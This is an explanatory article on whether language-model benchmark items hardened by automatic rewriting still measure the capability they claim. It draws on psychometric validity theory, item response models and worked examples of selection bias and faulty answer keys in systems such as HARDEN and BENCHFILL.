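# Do automatically hardened test items still measure the capability they claim to?

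## What a test score claims, and how an item can be hard for the wrong reason

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare what AI models can do. Each question or task, together with its scoring rule, is an item. Each item has an answer key, the answer or answers that the scorer counts as correct. When the best models get nearly every item right, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell those models apart, and its builders can write new items or harden the old ones. Hardening means changing items, by rule or with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text), so that models score lower. A change is answer-preserving if the correct answer stays the same.

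Hardened items may require more of the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. They may also require something else, such as tolerance for cluttered text. Educational psychologists developed a vocabulary for this problem decades ago for tests that people take, and most of it applies to language models.

### One contract item, before and after

ContractNLI is a benchmark of legal reading. Each item pairs a nondisclosure agreement with a short statement, and the model has to decide whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. One item uses a 1999 agreement between the drug companies CombiChem and DuPont Pharmaceuticals. The statement is that whoever receives confidential information must destroy or return some of it when the agreement ends. The correct label is "NotMentioned", and the language model Qwen 3.5 397B gave that label in all ten trials.

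*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) then hardened the item with a search program that repeatedly rewrites an item and keeps the versions on which the model does worst. The final version opens with new ceremonial paragraphs ("WITNESSETH: WHEREAS ...") about a possible business deal and the wish to protect what each side discloses. It ends with longer signature formalities and two addresses for legal notices. The binding clauses, the statement and the correct label are unchanged. The model got this version right in three out of ten trials, about the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

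A wrong answer to the original would fairly clearly mean that the model failed to see that the agreement has no clause on the matter. A wrong answer to the hardened version is harder to interpret. The model may have read the new wording about "protection and use" of information as a promise to give it back, which would be a real error of legal inference. Or the padding may have led it to the wrong label for reasons that have little to do with inference. The low score may also be partly luck, since the search could try up to 44 variants and favoured the lowest scores over only ten trials each.

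### Why test builders harden items

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could move it. They rated saturation as high when the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, as it was in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

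The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. The standard error depends on the number of items, and the team deliberately reduced the item counts of large tests in the calculation (10,000 items count as 100) so that a few very large tests would not dominate. With the true sizes, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same band, although their order barely changes. The index is also high when the top models have stalled at similar low scores, so a high value doesn't always mean that the task is solved. If a benchmark was sound to begin with, saturation near the ceiling may mean that the top models have mastered the task, in which case there is nothing to repair by hardening.

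Test builders also have reason to distrust high scores because test questions leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checks for leaks by giving a model five solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after it answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent Baidu model, went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and under 1%. The paper also recomputes each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first among four models to last. A model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised, so 68.6 is a lower bound on what ERNIE would score without leakage.

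It is less clear how much leaks distort comparisons. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original and paraphrased items across 47 public models and found that contamination mostly raises all the models' scores together. ERNIE would be one of the rare exceptions. But even when the ranking doesn't change, inflated scores matter to anyone who compares a score with a fixed cut-off, as developers do when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

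Hardening can restore some headroom when models already score near the maximum. In *VeRA* (2026), a system for generating new mathematics problems with checkable answers, hardened versions cut accuracy by about 16 points on two sets of competition problems where models had scored 85 to 90%. Accuracy barely changed on a set where they had scored 58%, and it rose from 32% to 45% on the hardest set. Part of the drop on one of the easy sets came from the problems being new, since models also scored lower on new instances of the same computations that weren't designed to be harder.

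### Constructs and validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a language model's capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Deductive reasoning and skill at software engineering are both constructs. Researchers infer constructs from scores, and validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support that inference.

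The standard account of what can go wrong comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who named two threats in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct, as when a test of deduction contains only one-step inferences. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Messick specified that this variance is reliable, meaning it recurs on every run, so more trials or more items of the same sort will not average it away.

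Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes an item harder for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick's example is heavy reading in a test of subject knowledge, which makes poor readers' knowledge scores too low. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* describes pupils whose mathematics scores partly reflect their English, and cites the American testing profession's rule that reading demands should be "kept to the minimum necessary" for the construct. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores when a clue in the format gives the answer away or the test-taker already knows the material, like a musician who has drilled the piece set for sight-reading or a model that has memorised GSM8K.

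A test can suffer from both threats at once, and hardening makes this quite likely. A search that keeps whatever lowers scores could fill a benchmark with one kind of trap. The trap would add irrelevant difficulty, and the test would no longer cover the kinds of reasoning whose items are hard to rewrite.

Which difficulty counts as irrelevant depends on the claim someone wants to make. Messick wrote that validity belongs to the meaning people give to the scores and "is not a property of the test or assessment as such". In the padded contract, the recitals are clutter if the claim is "this model can deduce what follows from a set of clauses", and failures they cause count against the test. But they are part of the job if the claim is "this model can work from real contracts", because real contracts are full of recitals. Kumaran and colleagues have this wider claim in mind. They want to know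 how models will cope with messy business documents, and they discard rewrites that would look out of place in the field. Messick allowed for this case, saying that the reading load is relevant if the performance a test is meant to predict also needs reading skill. He also called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal.

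The psychometrician Denny Borsboom locates validity differently. He holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that Messick's account spreads validity over so many considerations that it is hard to say where it is established, and that the account offers little help in working out what "reasoning" in a language model is. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but for hardened items the two views lead to much the same work. Followers of either have to find out whether reasoning or reading caused the lower score before they can treat it as a measure of reasoning.

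### A formula for success on an item

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. A widely used version has two parameters for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the ability of the test-taker, here a model, and b is the difficulty of the item, measured on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, P is exactly 0.5. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. If one model is a unit above the item's difficulty and another is a unit below, their chances of answering correctly are 0.88 and 0.12 when a = 2. When a = 0.5, they are 0.62 and 0.38, and the item gives much less evidence about which model is better. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response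 Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) explains, for a well-known physics test, that fixing every a at 1 gives the simpler Rasch model, and that a third parameter for each item can allow for guessing.

Suppose a model's chance of success on an item falls from 0.90 to 0.63 after hardening. If a starts at 1, the formula fits this fall equally well whether b rises by about 1.7 or b stays the same and a shrinks to about a quarter of its old value. We can tell which happened from the results of many models, but not from one. A more awkward problem is that the formula has a single θ, so b rises whether the item is harder because of clutter or because it needs a longer chain of deduction.

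*The Rasch Model as a Construct Validation Tool* (Baghaei, 2008) suggests a partial remedy, which is to re-examine items that do not fit the one-ability model, because they probably involve something irrelevant. This works when only a few items are flawed. But every item on a hardened test may contain the same kind of clutter, and then the items can all fit the model while measuring the same mixture of reasoning and reading.

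### The same drop from two different causes

Suppose a model needs two abilities to answer an item correctly. One is deduction, which the test is meant to measure. The other is reading tolerance, the ability to find and use what matters in text that is long, cluttered or oddly worded. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance that the model finds the relevant information multiplied by the chance that it deduces correctly once it has that information.

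On the original item the text is short and plain, so reading succeeds every time. Deduction succeeds nine times in ten:

0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90

After hardening, the model scores 0.63. One possibility is that the rewrite added clutter. Deduction is as easy as before, but the model now gets through the text only 70% of the time:

0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63

Another is that the rewrite added reasoning. The text is still plain, and the deduction is harder:

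0.63 × 1.00 = 0.63

Mixtures such as 0.75 × 0.84 fit as well. The score of 0.63 is no evidence for one combination over another, and running the item a thousand more times would only give a more precise estimate of that score. To separate the factors, someone has to measure one of them another way, for example by putting the same clutter around a question that needs hardly any deduction.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. Statisticians call such a model noncompensatory. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes it alongside the compensatory kind, in which the skills are added before the sum is converted to a probability. According to *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025), success is likely in a compensatory model when either skill is high, but in a noncompensatory model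 only when both are. For clutter, multiplying seems the better guess, because a model that has missed the decisive clause can hardly deduce the answer. But a strong reasoner might notice that something is missing and go back to look for it, in which case one skill would partly compensate for the other.

### Four causes of a lower score

A score can drop after hardening for any of four reasons, and the reason determines whether a reader should trust the score from before or after hardening as a measure of the construct.

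| Cause of the drop | Original score | Hardened score |
|---|---|---|
| The item needs more of the construct | Sound, for easier problems | Sound, for harder problems |
| The rewrite removed a shortcut | Too high | Closer to the truth |
| The rewrite added irrelevant difficulty | Sound | Too low |
| The answer key is wrong for the new version | Sound | Too low, whatever the model's ability |

A shortcut is a way to get an item right without the capability it is meant to test, such as recognising a famous problem by its wording. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to disguise programming problems while keeping their answers. They compared computationally easy problems, which have fast solution methods, with closely related hard ones, for which nobody knows a fast method. Average accuracy over twelve models fell from 86.0%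 to 56.4% on the easy problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the hard ones. If the disguise had simply made every problem harder to compute, one might expect a larger drop on the hard problems. The researchers think models had been recognising the textbook phrasing of the easy problems, which the rewrite removed.

That is plausible, but the same data are also consistent with every other cause in the table. The rewritten statements average 378 words, well above the norm for such problems. The rewriting strategies included adding true but unneeded constraints, stating numerical limits indirectly, and making an easy problem look as if it required advanced techniques. Recognizing that such a problem is easy is arguably part of algorithmic skill, so some of the drop may reflect difficulty that the test is meant to measure. Having to derive a limit that the original stated looks more like irrelevant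 difficulty. Among the programs that crashed, 27% had misread the input format, which has little to do with choosing the right algorithm. Three student programmers checked 480 rewritten statements by hand and judged 20 of them (4.2%) unfaithful to the original problem, and the researchers removed those. If the unchecked statements have the same fault rate, about 70 of the 2,114 in the benchmark still do not match their answer keys or contain some other error.

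Cleaner evidence that familiarity inflates scores comes from changing a task's requirements slightly while keeping the work about the same. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports runs on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions with new reference solutions and tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the modified versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could still come from modified tasks being slightly harder in their own right.

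A faulty answer key is perhaps the easiest cause to overlook. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of a financial item in which a rewrite changes the fiscal period. The correct answer changes too, so a model can be marked wrong against the old key. Faulty keys are common even in tests that nobody has hardened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 software repairs that experts had already screened. Engineers examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one, the scoring tests call for a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Some later models had seen the original repairs in training,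 which gave them an advantage on such tasks.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing, and the faulty ones make up about a sixth of the full 500. Wrong answer keys are concentrated among failed tasks because a correct answer never matches a wrong key. An automatic hardener also selects items that models fail, so without a strict check on the answers it will tend to collect wrong keys too.

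### How often AI benchmarks say what they measure

To sort out these causes, test builders need a definition of the construct and a way to tell a real drop from noise. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert readers to review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about two in five papers gave a definition that the field broadly agrees on. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it should.

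Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a serious gap for hardening, because the result is a difference between two scores. On a test of 200 items, a fall from 90% to 85% is about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two runs are independent, so chance could easily produce it.

The review also shows how often items make irrelevant demands before anyone hardens them. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, at least some items required a particular output format, which can itself cause a model to fail. Bean and colleagues advise builders to test such side skills separately and to allow retries, so that a formatting slip is not counted as a failure of reasoning. Their worked example is GSM8K, whose creators said its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each contributes.

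These percentages rest on judgement calls, and two readers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, including some tests that developers use to decide whether a model is dangerous.

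## How test items are hardened automatically

Methods for automatically hardening test items differ mainly in which part of the item they change. That choice determines whether the old answer key can still apply and what new demands the harder item is likely to introduce.

| What changes | What must stay fixed | What new demand may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Values in a template | The procedure that computes the answer | Longer bookkeeping, awkward numbers |
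| Question text | The question, every fact behind the answer, and the absence of facts that support another answer | Reading tolerance |
| Answer options | Which options are correct | Telling near-identical options apart, care with the answer format |
| Number of reasoning steps | The kind of reasoning (the answer itself usually changes) | Keeping track of intermediate results, knowledge for the added links |
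| Choice of items to keep | The spread of topics and skills | Whatever trips up the filtering model, wrong keys included |
| A whole agent task | The capability the task is for, and a scorer that works | Other capabilities, faulty tools, limits on time or steps |

Templates give the most trustworthy answer keys, because a program computes the answer from the same values that it puts into the question. GSM-Symbolic works this way with school mathematics. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model that chooses the values. One of its templates describes pieces that move and turn on a square board. The designer model sets the size of the board, the kinds of move and the number of each kind, up to 15. A simulator builds problems from these settings and works out where every piece ends up, so the keys are correct if the simulator is. The model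 under test then tries the problems, and the designer model uses the score to choose new settings. But when a problem grows from five moves to fifty, a lower score may come from losing track of the pieces, and whether that counts as a failure of spatial reasoning depends on what the test claims to measure.

Adding reasoning steps may also change what an item measures. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a chain of five steps correctly about 77% of the time and a chain of ten about 60%, although no single step has become harder. The added difficulty is fair if the item is meant to test long deductions, but if it is meant to test knowledge of the rules of deduction, the extra steps mostly test how consistently the model applies them.

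Changing the answer options, as in MMLU-Pro and LogiHard, can alter what a model has to do even if the question stays the same. Adversarial filtering drops the items that a chosen model gets right and leaves the rest unchanged, so the risk comes from what the remaining items have in common.

### How HARDEN searches

HARDEN, the system behind the padded CombiChem contract, changes the question text and keeps the expected answer. For an original item with answer y, it looks for a rewrite x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

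s(x′) = (1/T) Σ Grade(ŷₜ, y)

Here ŷₜ is the model's answer on trial t, and Grade is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. T is ten, so s is the share of right answers in ten trials. A rewrite has to pass three checks: correctness (everything the answer depends on is still there), realism (the text could plausibly occur in the field) and format (the benchmark's software can still run the item). Kumaran and colleagues also require a score above zero to exclude rewrites that make the task unsolvable, but this also discards sound items that are too hard for the model.

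Before the search starts, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 reads the items with their answers and lists eight to eleven "complexity axes", or ways to make the text harder to use. For FinQA, a benchmark of calculations from company reports, it listed ten. One is to shorten table labels to accountants' shorthand. Others are to add plausible neighbouring rows and subtotals, move a fact into a footnote, mix fiscal and calendar years, or scatter PDF-to-text conversion errors through the text.

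None of the ten can add a step of arithmetic, because the expected calculation has to stay the same. The list was generated from an instruction to find ways to "add realistic noise and obscurity". On FinQA, then, the search mostly varies how hard it is to find and read the right numbers. Some of that is part of a financial analyst's job, such as knowing which of two similar rows a question refers to. But a lower score on these items is poor evidence that the model is bad at calculating.

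In each of the search's four generations, Opus 4.8 writes 11 variants of the current best version, each changing it along a single axis. An axis ranks higher when its earlier variants passed the checks and when they lowered the score, with the second counting four times as much. For FinQA, the builders also gave shortened table labels a fixed bonus of 5, which equals the most any axis could get from the results of its earlier variants. A small penalty for repeating an axis on the same item partly offsets the bonus, but the FinQA set probably still leans towards one kind of difficulty.

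Opus 4.8 also checks the variants. For correctness, one call lists the minimum information the answer depends on, and three more calls each compare the variant with that list. At least two of the three must approve. For realism, three calls rate the variant against a rubric that an agent compiled from outside sources, which for FinQA included American stock-market filings. The approved variant on which the model scores lowest becomes the parent of the next generation, unless the old parent's score was lower. Ties go to the version on which the model's answers vary more. After the fourth generation, the best version replaces the original only if its score is strictly lower.

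### What happened to the scores

Kumaran and colleagues took 200 items each from the benchmarks FinQA, ContractNLI and PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. They ran the search separately against three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model (35, 122 and 397 billion parameters), with reasoning mode off. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows.

| Benchmark | 35B | 122B | 397B |
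|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 71.6 → 49.4 | 72.4 → 59.6 | 73.8 → 60.5 |
| PubMedQA | 76.1 → 50.4 | 77.7 → 33.5 | 76.8 → 37.9 |
| ContractNLI | 70.5 → 53.8 | 72.9 → 54.3 | 71.4 → 60.0 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.7 percentage points. This average includes the items that the search failed to harden, which were nearly half. Asking Opus 4.8 for a single harder rewrite, with the same checks afterwards, hardly worked. Accuracy fell by one or two points on FinQA, stayed level on ContractNLI and rose by four to six points on PubMedQA.

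Scores on the hardened sets cannot be used to rank the three models, because the search tailored each set to one of them. On the hardened PubMedQA items, the smallest model scores highest. Nobody has tested whether items hardened against one model are also hard for another, or whether reasoning mode would restore the lost accuracy. In a small trial, reasoning made no consistent difference to accuracy, but that trial used only original items. Reasoning may help more with hardened items, where the model has to pick the relevant fact out of a messy document.

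In the single rewrites, when Opus 4.8 could search the web for legal conventions, it often added boilerplate like the recitals in the CombiChem agreement around unchanged clauses. Average accuracy on ContractNLI stayed within about two points of the original, so such padding does not usually mislead these models. The fall from 1.0 to 0.3 in the contract example must come from unusually misleading wording, bad luck or both.

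### Whether the answers survive

Rewriting items this way is useful only if the original answers remain correct, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Kumaran and colleagues picked 20 rewrites each from the FinQA and PubMedQA runs, half of which the correctness check had accepted and half rejected. Three paid participants with jobs in finance or health care judged each rewrite, with the changes highlighted. A majority accepted 39 of the 40 rewrites, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected.

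The check may be far too strict, which would waste good rewrites but not harm the test. Or the participants may have been unable to spot the faults, since the researchers had screened them for occupation and not for skill. The results don't show which explanation is right. The participants also approved all 20 rewrites that passed the check, but this is weak evidence that those rewrites are good, because they approved nearly everything.

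The team then ran a second study on 25 FinQA pairs, most of which they or a language model had deliberately broken. Co-authors judged whether the old answer still held and dropped four pairs they disagreed on. On the remaining 21, the check matched their verdict 18 times (86%, 95% interval 65–95%). It caught all ten errors a language model had planted and five of the seven people had planted. It also rejected one of the four sound rewrites.

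This shows the check can recognise a broken item, which the first study didn't establish. It doesn't show how many broken items pass it in a real search. The two errors the check missed were a mismatched location and a shifted time period in a table. Two of the FinQA axes, ambiguous table lookups and ambiguous periods, push rewrites toward errors like these.

There was no second study for PubMedQA, which had by far the largest drops, and no study of either kind for ContractNLI. PubMedQA's answers may also be the easiest to disturb, since one added caveat can make "maybe" a better answer than "yes". On the hardened PubMedQA items, the largest model's answers seem to be split between the expected label and one other label. Either a wrong answer key or a successful trap would produce that pattern.

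The check also tests mainly for missing facts. In ContractNLI, the label "NotMentioned" depends on information being absent, so added text can make it wrong even if no facts are removed. In the CombiChem contract, the answer key still seems correct because the new recitals don't mention returning or destroying information.

### Selection by luck

Suppose all 44 variants of an item are as difficult as the original, and the model's true accuracy on each is 0.8. With ten trials each, most variants will score seven, eight or nine out of ten. Any single variant has about a 3% chance of scoring five or less, but the chance that at least one of the 44 does so is about 77%, and the lowest measured accuracy averages about 0.49. The search would then report a fall of 0.31 on average, even though the rewrites had no effect on difficulty.

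The effect shrinks slowly as the number of variants falls. If only 20 of the 44 pass the checks, the lowest score still averages about 0.55. If the true accuracy is 0.95, the lowest of 44 scores averages about 0.76. Only items that the model always gets right or always gets wrong are unaffected.

Running new trials of a version after the search has chosen it removes the bias. These trials played no part in the choice, so their average will be close to the version's true accuracy, which is 0.8 in the example. Ten new trials for each of 200 chosen items take 2,000 model calls, compared with up to 88,000 for the search itself.

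Kumaran and colleagues do not describe retesting the winning version of each item, so its reported accuracy appears to come from the same ten answers that were used to select it. Their single-rewrite comparison had only one variant and one set of ten trials per item, so part of HARDEN's advantage comes from having up to 44 chances to record a low score. Their confidence intervals do not account for this, because they allow for a different choice of items but treat the recorded answers as fixed.

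Luck alone cannot explain the results on the 122 PubMedQA items that the search hardened against the largest model. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 30.7%, far below the 76% that luck would give an unchanged item with a true accuracy of 95%. But luck can exaggerate a real fall. If all 44 variants had a true accuracy of 60%, the lowest score would average about 26%. The real fall from 95% to 60% would still be large, but only about half the measured fall. The contract example has the same weakness. With 44 variants at a true accuracy of 60%, more than nine in ten searches would produce a score of three out of ten or lower.

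The template experiments show selection by luck, because Dsouza and colleagues did test their chosen settings on new problems. Their system aims for a given score rather than the lowest possible one. Across three tasks and three designing models, the settings that looked best during the search missed the target by 4.7 points on average. On larger sets of new problems, the same settings missed it by 8.7 points, and the miss grew in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. Scores on larger sets have less random error, so without selection the average miss should have shrunk.

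To find out how much of a drop in score is due to chance, a builder can also score the unchanged item 44 times, with ten trials each time, and keep the lowest result. Any apparent hardening in that result comes from selection alone.

### What wrong keys do to the scores

A search for low-scoring variants selects those with wrong answer keys as well as those on which the model was unlucky, because a model that reasons correctly scores badly against a wrong key. If one rewrite in ten breaks its key and the check misses 2 in 17 of those, as it did in the 21-pair study, about 1.2% of all variants are broken but approved. The chance that a set of 44 variants includes at least one of these is about 40%, and it will often have the lowest score. HARDEN's rule against zero scores removes some of them, but not those on which the model still gives the old answer once or twice in ten trials.

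Now take a finished test in which 10% of the items have a wrong key, and suppose that models match the key on 20% of those items. A model that gets 85% of the sound items right will score

0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 20% = 78.5%

and a model that gets 95% of them right will score

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%.

The weaker model loses 6.5 points and the stronger one loses 7.5, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to nine. In general, a model's loss is the share of wrong keys multiplied by the difference between its accuracy on sound items and on broken ones, so the loss grows with ability. Even a model that answers every sound item correctly scores only 92%, and someone who doesn't know about the wrong keys will mistake the missing 8% for room for improvement.

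Wrong answer keys can reverse the ranking of two models. If a rewrite changes an item's correct answer but the key stays the same, a stronger model is more likely to notice the change and be marked wrong. Suppose 30% of the keys are wrong, and on the other items the stronger model scores 95% and the weaker one 85%. If the stronger model never matches a wrong key and the weaker one matches 30% of them, their overall scores are 66.5% and 68.5%.

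Test builders can use the same arithmetic to bound the share of wrong keys. If a model scores 96% and also matches a fifth of the wrong keys, at most 5% of the keys can be wrong. If every model does badly on a test, the arithmetic can't rule out a large share of wrong keys.

### Rewriting to a target difficulty

HARDEN always selects for lower scores, which makes it so prone to collecting luck and errors. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, aim for a chosen difficulty instead. They used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of the items in 25 benchmarks, mostly from the results of 12 language models, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. AIME24 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and the five widest gaps in their difficulties together cover about half of the scale. A model that improved only on problems in those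 gaps might get the same AIME24 score as before.

Their method, BENCHFILL, takes the widest gap and aims for its midpoint. It selects the four items closest to that difficulty and has a language model write four new versions of each, with up to 16 nearby items and their difficulties as a guide. GPT-5.4 checks that the answer to each new version is right. Models whose abilities are already known then attempt it, and the program looks for the difficulty b that makes their results most likely, which means the b that maximises

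Σⱼ [cⱼ log σ(θⱼ − b) + (Kⱼ − cⱼ) log(1 − σ(θⱼ − b))].

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, Kⱼ is its number of attempts, and cⱼ is how many it got right. σ(θⱼ − b) is its chance of success under the Rasch model. New versions that come closer to the target serve as starting points for the next round. After at most eight rounds, human experts review the best candidate and add it to the benchmark without replacing any existing item.

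Adding three new items to each benchmark shrank its three widest gaps by a total of 33%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Items placed exactly at the midpoints would have shrunk them by 35%. The chosen items were on average only 0.005 from their targets, but the true distance is probably larger. The 0.005 figure appears to rest on the same difficulty estimates used to pick each item from up to 128 candidates, so here too some items may have been picked because their estimates were close to the target by chance.

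Aiming for a target difficulty still has advantages. A broken item that nearly every model fails ranks among the hardest, so it can't fill a gap in the middle of the scale. Several models' results determine an item's difficulty, so one model's quirks affect it less. And because the original items stay in the test, anyone can compare how models do on old and new ones.

BENCHFILL still cannot establish that a new item is difficult for the right reason, because either a longer deduction or confusing wording can raise b. This matters more as the share of new items grows. Sun and colleagues have released versions of AIME24, AIME25 and AIME26 in which the rewriting program produced at least 40% of the problems, and a version of AMC23, another mathematics set, in which it produced half. The answers to these problems are also new, so their correctness depends on the model's check and the human review.

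### Harder tasks for agents

An agent is a language model that takes many steps using tools such as a web browser or programming environment. Systems that harden agent tasks mostly generate new tasks with new answer keys, and they check the keys by running something.

*Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called TRACE, which starts from a task in GAIA, a benchmark of web research and tool use. An agent follows the known solution, adds complications on the way and records every action and result. It then writes a question whose answer is the final result. A validator repeats each recorded tool call, compares the outputs and reviews the logic. A second model that has not seen the record then tries the task with the same tools, and TRACE rejects or reworks any task that this model solves reliably.

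Repeating the recorded steps is good evidence that they work. It is weaker evidence that the answer key is correct, because the question can be ambiguous even when the steps run perfectly. The last filter also tends to keep faulty tasks, since a solver is at least as likely to fail an unanswerable question as a hard one.

After two rounds, four models that had scored between 25.5% and 45.5% on GAIA scored between 13.0% and 18.8% on the new tasks. These tasks are harder, but they separate the four models less, with the spread falling from 20 points to about 6. The models also wrote longer answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the tasks are harder and not just noisier. But a confusing question could also make a model write more.

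Making a test item harder can also change the capability it tests. One GAIA task asks for the volume of a fish bag, which an agent can look up in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. TRACE turned it into a question about how much fish someone could carry in open cylinders made from five square metres of sheet metal, with at most 80 kg in each. The agent still has to find the paper, but most of the work is now optimisation with calculus. The team welcomes this change as "capability transposition", but it means the new score no longer mainly measures whether an agent can find facts on the web.

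*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stores two plans for every scientific task. The "concept" specifies the field, the type of data and the operations that the task should test. The "recipe" specifies how to build the question, the data files and the answer. When a task proves too easy, the system can revise only the recipe or change the concept too. A reader of these records could tell whether a harder task still has the same target. In one case, agents had to count molecules by counting distinct genetic barcodes. The revised data contained sequencing errors, so some distinct barcodes came from the same molecule, and all three attempts failed. Real sequencing data contain such errors, so the added difficulty seems relevant.

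It is harder to judge whether the answer keys are correct. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a set of tasks, and both models rated the quality of both sets. In materials science, average accuracy over ten models fell from 95.7% on a human-written benchmark to 70.2% and 77.6% on the new sets. The rating for unambiguous, checkable answers also fell, from 4.76 out of 5 to 3.49 and 3.93. Still, GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 96.0% on the set by GPT-5.6 Sol, so few of those keys can be wrong unless the two OpenAI models share the same mistakes. The best score on the set by Opus 4.8 was 90.0%, so the keys for 10 to 13% of its tasks could be wrong.

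In cybersecurity, more of a task can be checked by running it. For *EvoProbe*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write hacking exercises, each with a working environment, a scoring script and a reference solution. They ran the solution to confirm that the scorer worked, dropped exercises on which one fairly strong model got full marks, and had people make the final decision. They kept 66 of the 169 candidates, but this is not a pass rate, because the design called for exactly one task per category from each writing model in each round.

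For the second round, the models writing the tasks received a diagnosis of where solvers had gone wrong. One solver had overlooked that a signature scheme used the same secret number twice. A new task then used two secret numbers that differ by a known constant, which requires the same insight in a less familiar form, as hardening should. The mean score fell modestly, from 4.07 to 3.59 out of 10, between two sets of 18 tasks. All eight models scored lower, but they all faced the same tasks, so a second set that happened to be slightly harder could have produced all eight declines.

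Another way to keep out impossible tasks is to reward differences between models' scores. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each batch of new tasks by how badly two models do and how far apart their scores are, then tests other models on the resulting tasks. When Chen and colleagues left out this feedback and simply asked for harder versions of the AIME problems, three strong models got every one right. The full system lowered the same three models' scores from 83–90% to 14–54%.

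Hardening changed what the problems test. In one AIME problem, the task is to count the ways to place chips on a grid so that no more will fit. The final version uses a smaller grid, adds a rule for discarding some arrangements afterwards, and includes irrelevant material. According to the researchers' own analysis, it now also tests whether a model follows instructions and ignores irrelevant material. Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, found that only about 80% of the final tasks measured the intended capability, and people agreed with its verdicts on this point just 68% of the time. It also found the scoring unreliable on 7 to 10% of the tasks.

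Limits on time, steps or output length can add to an item's difficulty. Solvers in the hacking exercises had 20 minutes and 30 steps per attempt, so they may fail a longer task only because they run out of time. In the AIME experiment, a model's output could not exceed 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Kimi-K2.5 used an average of 14,218 tokens on the original problems and 28,982 on the hardened ones. With an average that close to the limit, many of its attempts must have approached or reached it, and the model may have failed some problems because it ran out of tokens.

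## Hardening by adding irrelevant or difficult text

The simplest way to harden an item is to add an irrelevant sentence. If the sentence is irrelevant, the old answer key still applies. But when the score falls, the cause is hard to identify. The model may have failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information, or there may have been good reason to treat the added sentence as relevant. Researchers have argued over this since 2024, when a team at Apple used such sentences to argue that language models do not really reason.

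### GSM-Symbolic and the kiwi problem

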